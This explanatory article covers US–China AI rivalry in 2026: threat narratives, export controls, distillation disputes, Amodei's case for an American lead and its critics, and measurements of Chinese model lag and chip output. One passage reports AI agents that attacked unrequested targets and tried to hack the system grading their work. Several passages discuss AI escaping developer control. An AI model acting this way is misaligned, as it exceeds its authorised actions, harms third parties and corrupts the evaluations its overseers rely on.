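# US–China competition in AI and the use of risk narratives in diplomacy on AI governance

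## The two rivals and what they disagree about

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the strongest systems, and their governments accuse each other of abusing or hoarding the technology. The governments have also begun to talk about dangers they share. They disagree about whether the other side's AI is a threat and whether saying so in public makes matters worse.

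Most of these disagreements came up over three days in September 2026. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and warned of the danger if China took the lead. On Sunday, President Donald Trump played down the idea of a slowdown, saying the US was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins", as The Korea Times reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). On Monday, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

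In the Chinese text, which Legal Daily printed in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), Guo objected to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), has "fear-mongering" instead. The Chinese wording is more useful because it is more specific. A threat narrative is a public account of why a rival's AI is dangerous, given to justify a policy. Beijing means the phrase as a rebuke, but such an account can be true, and Chinese officials give their own accounts of the dangers of American AI.

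### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example in the spring of 2026 was Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Training and running such a model takes compute, meaning advanced chips and the processing power they supply. In its scenarios for the rivalry in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The US has a large advantage in compute. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a White House figure, reported by *Fortune*, that the US has 74 percent of the world's compute.

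Washington tries to protect that advantage with export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking tools or related services to other countries. Companies need a US license to sell certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would review applications for these licenses case by case, subject to conditions, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

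A developer short of compute can use distillation to copy part of a stronger model's ability with less compute. It sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. American accusers say the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

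Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and run or modify the model without going through Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot says makes it the largest model of its kind (Chan, 2026). Most leading American models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's system and never get a copy of the model. Open weights complicate the rivalry. Microsoft offers its cloud customers R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Global Times noted.

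Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Amodei sees a warning sign in an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same fault.

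Any agreement to guard against such things needs a way for each party to verify that the other is complying. Amodei proposes that companies admit a team of embedded evaluators, outside experts who have continuing, employee-like access and can report whether a company keeps its safety commitments, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has promised to admit such a team. Verification is harder between governments, because neither Beijing nor Washington would have much reason to trust the other country's evaluators to report on their own country's companies.

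### Who speaks and who decides

No single American institution makes policy on Chinese AI. The White House sets the direction, which under Trump is to stay ahead. The Treasury runs the talks with Beijing about shared dangers, because the two governments placed their AI dialogue inside their existing trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the US and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Commerce Department decides which chips China may buy by granting or refusing licenses. The security agencies are also involved. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

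Congress writes the statutes and can complicate an administration's plans through hearings, investigations and oversight. Yun Sun, who directs the China program at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, made that point to VOA in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), but she expected Trump's own preferences to stay influential after the November midterm elections. AI companies also make their case directly to Congress. In testimony for a December 2025 Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

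The American companies are also unusually vocal. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Some companies also set their own China policies. Anthropic, for example, refuses its models to users in China and to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Critics point out that companies asking for limits on their Chinese competitors stand to gain from those limits. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they regulate. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning against evidence from other sources, but it does not make the warning false.

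In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the line, and the state bodies work within it. The foreign ministry presents that line abroad, and the commerce ministry responds on trade, chips and distillation. The Cyberspace Administration is the main regulator of the Chinese internet and also publishes statements by other parts of the government. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, it published a text by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that called for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and both civilian and military uses of AI, as EFE reported in *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, drafts the five-year plans that steer investment toward industries such as AI.

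Foreign AI safety experts are more likely to meet a different body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. This network of existing Chinese institutions represents the country in talks with other governments' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, judged that it had the government's support, although they could not establish the exact relationship. They also found no sign that it had a mandate to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

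State media do not all carry the same authority. The news agency Xinhua relayed Guo's reply almost word for word. *Global Times* writes more bluntly than a ministry would, and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The authority of Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, is harder to judge. Officials often use it to signal policy thinking, and in late August 2026 it set conditions for AI talks with the US, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

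The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, which compete through open models, low prices and quick commercial rollout. Berkowitz wrote that no one in China was having the kind of second thoughts that the American executives had on September 12. That may be true of the companies, but it is hard to reconcile with Chen's text, a warning about AI that a security minister published that same weekend.

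### Three dangers that the debate runs together

Warnings about AI and China often mix three dangers: autocratic states could use AI for repression, individuals could use it to make biological weapons, and AI itself could seize power. All three appear in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, a summary of an earlier Amodei essay.

A rival state's AI can be dangerous without any technical failure. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly and was secure from criminals would still alarm Washington if the owner were the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic says it focuses on the Party because no other regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Chen has a similar fear of the US. He writes that "certain nations and organizations" have AI that can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, and he treats this as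 a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. He also describes foreign spy agencies using AI to harvest Chinese data. Both governments think advanced AI is dangerous in the hands of a hostile power, and each has the other in mind.

The two countries have no common remedy for that danger because each side's response to it looks like an attack to the other. American export controls are the clearest example. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that each side wants to be sure the other cannot create a technological chokepoint against it. Lee said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that is restricting its access to compute.

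Both governments have raised concerns about criminals or terrorists misusing AI. In September 2025 China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the United Nations Security Council that terrorist groups, extremist forces and transnational criminal networks could exploit AI, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. In May 2026 Bessent gave nearly the same reason for opening talks with Beijing, "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Neither government gains if a private group uses AI to design a pathogen, which could spread in both countries.

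The two countries have a similar common interest in preventing loss of control of AI. When Bloomberg asked Guo on September 15 to explain the previous day's answer, Guo said that safeguards must keep AI from "getting out of control", and distinguished this from its "abuse and misuse", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Two weeks later, Bessent's list of subjects for the bilateral talks included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, it would take over both Chinese and American machines.

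The two shared dangers, misuse and loss of control, call for different work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) traces misuse to developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A Chinese and an American laboratory could each do all of this without settling which country should lead.

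In practice the three dangers are hard to separate. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to an intelligence service as to a criminal gang, so a warning about Mythos can be a warning about either. The remedies also conflict. Slowing down reduces the risk of losing control, but Amodei concedes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Beyond that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and the danger from a rival state would grow. In its post, Yuyuantantian addressed the same difficulty from Beijing's side, calling for the parties to work together to draw a clear line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition". Before the talks began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested getting around the problem by discussing chip exports in separate meetings, so that the conversation about risks would have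 a better atmosphere.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Since late September 2026 the two governments have used different names for the technology. On September 29, hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times, which printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, described the aim as improving the technology's public image amid growing opposition. The order applies to executive branch letters, websites, reports and other documents, but it does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations or contracts.

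For now, the order gives the new term "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which would cover a spam filter. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

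Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human beings at every kind of mental task. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), pointed out that the official usage invites confusion. Senator Bernie Sanders still uses the older sense when he proposes to ban superintelligence, and does not mean ordinary AI such as spam filters.

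Beijing still uses the term "artificial intelligence". After meeting Xi in Washington in September, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The Trump administration's US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and Guo's "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" are the same talks. When Bessent described plans in November for exchanges with China on super intelligence, he meant AI in general, including the models that companies in both countries already sell.

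## The argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger free societies

On September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, Bessent told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins at AI. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and that even the large American defense budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Amodei agreed, and warned in a passage naming Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reprints and then criticizes the passage.

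Neither remark explains how a better AI model in China would harm people in a free country. Amodei and Anthropic have explained this piece by piece in texts published since January 2025.

### From a better model to a threat

Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will soon give whoever controls it great military and economic power.
2. A country whose models are ahead can turn that lead into power over other countries.
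3. An authoritarian government would use such power to repress its own people and to coerce others.
4. A country that gets far enough ahead can stay ahead.
5. Democracies must therefore stay ahead of China and deny it the means to catch up.

The claim about power starts from Amodei's recurring image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that outdoes the best human experts in most fields and runs as many copies at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a government with 100 million such geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. Forecasts like this have become easier to believe. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as the best evidence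 that two American companies now dominate progress at the frontier.

Amodei illustrates how a lead in AI becomes power over others by comparing a nation that has powerful AI, facing one that is three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic adds that a government that controls a model with a new ability, such as picking targets or finding software flaws, could field it "in weeks, not years". It also argues that better AI would shorten development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in models would grow into a lead in other technologies.

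The premise about repression assumes that dictators today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, since many people will go only so far, and that AI would remove this limit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes AI systems that could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, drones that could follow every citizen, and personal AI agents that could get to know people over years and gradually shape their opinions. Amodei fears that a government that could do this at home and faced no equally powerful rival abroad might establish a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

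Amodei argues that a leader in AI would stay ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever is in front improves faster. Compute has a similar effect, because laboratories find better training methods by running experiments, and those with more chips can run more of them.

The conclusion also depends on a claim missing from the premises, that denying China chips will work. Export controls would achieve little if Chinese engineers could make up for the shortage with cleverer methods. Anthropic replies that such methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, since finding them takes compute.

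### How the wording developed

Most of this argument predates today's AI models. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the US as the world leader in AI within a decade. The commissioners saw Beijing's use of AI against its own population as a warning to free societies. They also advised the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. But they treated AI as a family of technologies that would spread through the economy and the armed forces, and their case did not depend on one decisive kind of system arriving within a few years.

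Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* on January 6, 2025, that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. They urged the incoming administration to seek "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to American models in some respects and, by DeepSeek's account, had cost far less to train. Many people took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, answered that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. He argued that when a better method halves the cost of a given level of ability, companies spend the same money on a smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He expected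 AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and said that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but hardly a hundred billion dollars' worth.

Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the US and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China could get them, both countries would have it, but Amodei did not expect that balance to hold, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and already had a large industrial base. This claim is stronger than the one about a Chinese lead, because it implies that even equality is dangerous. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the aim was only to prevent military dominance, and that China should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

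*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, gives an account of repression and ranks the actors to fear. It puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The essay is blunter about chips than its predecessors. Amodei likens selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

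In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set the goal at a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It divided the contest into four fronts: how capable the models are, how widely each country uses them at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and which societies stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. The company rejected the word "race" because the contest has no finish line. Some of its reasons for wanting a lead had little to do with Chinese conquest. It argued that closely matched companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests, and that governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

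A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI's effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons, said it could be even greater, and proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools with each other, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries would accept the coalition's standards to join.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* instead treated the American lead as room for American companies to slow down. Amodei also warned that China's laboratories would run risks with uncontrolled AI that American companies were "carefully preventing".

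### Winning, bargaining or stopping

People who accept parts of this argument want very different policies. They differ most clearly over what to do if evaluators find a serious fault in the newest American model that might lead it to escape its developers' control and would take a year to fix. The size of the American lead matters in that case. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra put it at six to nine months, and said it might be about 18 months if Chinese developers were not distilling American models.

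Trump and Bessent want the US to win the AI race outright. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the US, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On this view, an American company should fix its model while it keeps building the next one, and the government should clear the way for data centers.

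Bessent's position is more complicated than the slogans. In May Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead, which is an argument for using a lead as leverage (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent also told the House Financial Services Committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", with safety taken into account (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). But Bessent has not accepted that American companies should give up any of their lead for safety.

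Anthropic accepts that. It wants to build a lead, use part of it to proceed more cautiously, and negotiate with Beijing while still ahead. With a lead of six to nine months, the company in the example could stop for most of the year it needs, but not all of it. With 18 months, it could finish the repair and still be ahead. This explains why Anthropic asks for both tighter export controls and a slowdown. The two demands are compatible if the controls provide a lead large enough to slow down without falling behind.

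The bargaining half of the plan is weaker. Anthropic says productive talks on safety are most likely when the US has a large advantage, and Beijing may well take talks more seriously if it is behind. But a large lead would also give Washington less reason to make concessions, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect that an agreement would keep it behind.

Others treat the technology itself as the main danger, whoever builds it. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on the day of Bessent's speech and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who thinks this would say the company should stop until it understands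 the fault, however long that takes and whatever China does in the meantime. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review on the forum LessWrong, saw only two possible outcomes, an international treaty that controls AI or a race between American and Chinese companies toward superintelligence.

A unilateral US stop would not remove the danger, because Chinese laboratories could carry on and run the same risks a little later. Even Bauschard, a severe critic of Amodei, concedes that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. People who want to stop therefore need China's agreement more than anyone else does.

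### Does the argument hold together?

Many critics first dispute the assumption that a government that represses its own citizens will also threaten other countries. They argue that a surveillance state in China does not by itself endanger anyone in Canada or Japan. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in *Current Affairs*, mocks Amodei's picture of "the democracies" in battle with "the autocracies" as childlike, and says this picture makes an arms race look necessary.

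Amodei gives two answers. The first is that repression matters even if it stays within one country. He writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims, and that a world divided into autocratic blocs would be terrible even if none could conquer the others. The second is that the threat to other countries comes more from unequal power than from the form of government. If only one country's military had the AI geniuses, he writes, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice.

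The second answer is better, but it applies to every country. If unmatched power is the danger, an American monopoly should also worry people who live elsewhere. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made this argument about Anthropic in September. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is grotesque, but the reasoning resembles Amodei's. Preferring an American lead requires believing that elections, courts and a free press would restrain American leaders better than anything restrains the Communist Party. That belief is reasonable, but Amodei says these institutions are already weakening in some democracies.

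Bauschard questions what a "lead" in AI means. A country can be ahead in model test scores, cyber offense, cyber defense, robotics, manufacturing or its institutions' use of AI without being ahead in all of them. In Bauschard's view, an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if a Chinese system could break into American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire made a related criticism of Anthropic's scenarios, arguing that the real Chinese threat was "good enough" AI at a fraction of the price, which businesses and governments around the world would adopt by default.

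Anthropic has partly addressed this. Its four fronts include adoption at home and abroad, and it concedes that China could win on those fronts with slightly weaker models. It also has an example that nearly passes Bauschard's test. Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the company argues, the Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Chhabra likewise argues that six to nine months with superior hacking tools really matters. "Lead" therefore has a fairly clear meaning in cyberspace, but Amodei has not defined it as clearly for drones, which were the example in September of how China might dominate democracies.

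It is also hard to see how a lead of months would let one country dominate another. Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen is about a gap of three years, roughly four to six times the lead that Chhabra describes. The US has been months ahead for some time and does not dominate China. A Chinese lead of the same size might not let China dominate the US either.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a reason to expect this in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He argued that progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, may be gradual, rather than arriving at one moment with a sudden jump in military power, as is usually assumed. Governments also do not adopt a technical breakthrough the moment it is made, as the history of military innovation shows. Horowitz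 worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the Pentagon is slow to use them, and that China will arrive later but adopt faster. Bauschard adds that drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide by itself.

The best reply is that past leads are a poor guide to future ones. A six-month lead meant less when people did nearly all the work of building AI. If AI does much of that work, six months could bring as much progress as several years used to, and the gap could keep widening. Amodei thinks this has begun, and dates the sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. Anthropic's claim that governments could field new abilities within weeks is believable for hacking, which is entirely software, but much less so for drones, which still have to be built.

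Amodei argues against trusting nuclear weapons to deter a conqueror who has better AI, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that watch for launches. He admits that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to rely on that. This precautionary reasoning also works against a race. If a small chance of disaster justifies seeking a lead, a small chance that the lead provokes a war has to count as well. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or attack American interests before the advantage became permanent.

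Amodei's claim that a leader can stay ahead gets less attention, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's own account of the last few years. American companies have had more chips, more money and better models, yet Chinese companies have stayed close behind, partly by distilling American models. A Chinese company in the lead would have the same problem. American companies could study its products, and if it published its weights they could download them. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private, which would make catching up harder. It also expects AI's growing role in research to favor whoever has the most compute. For now that is the US, so the premise supports a lasting American lead more than a lasting Chinese one. China would first have to overcome its shortage of chips. The premise is therefore a good argument for export controls, but it does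 little to show that a Chinese takeover is close.

The last objection is that a Chinese government might not be able to control its AI. Amodei warns that AI may escape its developers' control, but he also describes a Chinese government using the same AI as an obedient weapon. Bauschard calls this a contradiction. A contributor to *China won't win the AI race*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the doubt more cautiously, calling it "a big if" whether anyone could control AGI at all.

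The charge that Amodei contradicts himself fails, because his warning covers both cases. If the Chinese projects lose control of their AI, the result is a disaster for everyone, and if they keep control, they can dominate democracies. His argument does not depend on which is more likely. But American projects could end in the same two ways, so Amodei needs a reason to think that American companies are less likely to lose control. His reason is that they are careful, and Anthropic supports this by pointing to thin safety testing at Chinese laboratories. Yet an American incident, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, and his essay says that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. American laboratories may be more careful than Chinese ones, but not by enough to make an American victory safe, and on this point Amodei's essay is closer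 to Coxon's position than to Trump's.

### The companies' interest in the argument

Anthropic stands to gain if governments believe this argument. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race while its chief executive called for a slower one. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, reported that the state newspaper China Daily said the call for a slowdown served to blunt China's advance, win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

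Other technology companies used the argument to oppose regulation before Anthropic used it to seek chip controls. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the argument against regulation. Bessent also seems to have used it, in his September speech, to persuade Americans who object to data centers near their homes. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a "handy solution" for an industry whose product is unpopular.

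This history is a good reason not to accept anyone's claims without evidence. A company that profits from a claim has a motive to make it whether or not it is true, so its statement is weak evidence either way. Judging whether Chinese laboratories are months or years behind, and what Beijing would do with a lead, requires evidence that other people can check.

Some of Anthropic's statements and actions run against its interest, which makes them more credible. The company turns away Chinese-owned customers. Amodei lists AI companies among the groups that might abuse powerful AI, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. In a separate statement on American AI leadership, he answered the charge that state regulation would hand China the lead by saying that the real risk was filling Chinese data centers with American chips. Restricting chip sales would cost chipmakers money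 but not Anthropic, which does not sell chips. Anthropic also cites executives at Chinese laboratories who say that a shortage of compute is holding them back. These executives have no wish to help Anthropic, but they do have a reason to complain, because they want to buy the chips.

A commercial interest can also shape an argument without making any part of it false. Anthropic sells frontier models, and it treats their intelligence as the most important of its four fronts. A company that sold robots or cheap models might well have ranked the fronts differently.

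Karpf grants that Amodei's fears are sincere, but objects that even an honest executive with a sound argument should not be the one to decide how fast the industry moves. Karpf also does not think the industry can police itself.

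## What the evidence shows about China's AI and its uses

The case for fearing a Chinese lead rests on factual claims, and people outside the AI companies have checked many of them. They have looked at how far behind Chinese models are, how many chips China has, how its government uses AI, how safe its models are and what China wants from the technology.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Nobody can measure the gap between the two countries' AI models directly, because companies on both sides keep some models private. As a proxy, researchers take the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and work out how long ago a closed model, usually American, first performed as well.

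*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days open-weight models trailed the leading models on December 3, 2026. It uses a benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

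The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, compared with 130 days at launch for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks models can finish, measured by how long they take a human expert, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

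In cybersecurity, which matters most to the security argument, the gap is even wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

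The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

The US government's own test results fall within this range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tasks, CAISI placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but CAISI judged its hacking abilities well below those of the strongest closed American models.

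Chinese models were therefore roughly three to seven months behind in 2026, depending on the skill and the test. Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months is somewhat higher but overlaps this range, and it came from a company that benefits from the argument. No public measurement tests Chhabra's other claim, that the US lead would be 18 months without distillation.

### How much computing power China has

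The American advantage in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

The estimate starts from memory. An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and the best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is scarce in China. Epoch added up how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support:

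| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before US controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's output comes to 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Epoch also compared the two by peak speed, using Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, as the unit. By that measure, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million. The gap in total computing power is about 25-fold because Huawei makes a quarter as many chips and the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful.

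The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative. Comparing chips by peak speed also overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better when chips are compared by how fast they move data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast a finished model runs. Even by that measure, its output is at most a few percent of Nvidia's.

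A second estimate, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research organization, makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei will produce two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still finds that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Council's analysis argues for keeping export controls, but its assumptions weaken the case for them, which makes the result more convincing.

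Chip counts can give a very different impression. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese chipmakers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60 percent, but both figures count a weak chip the same as a strong one.

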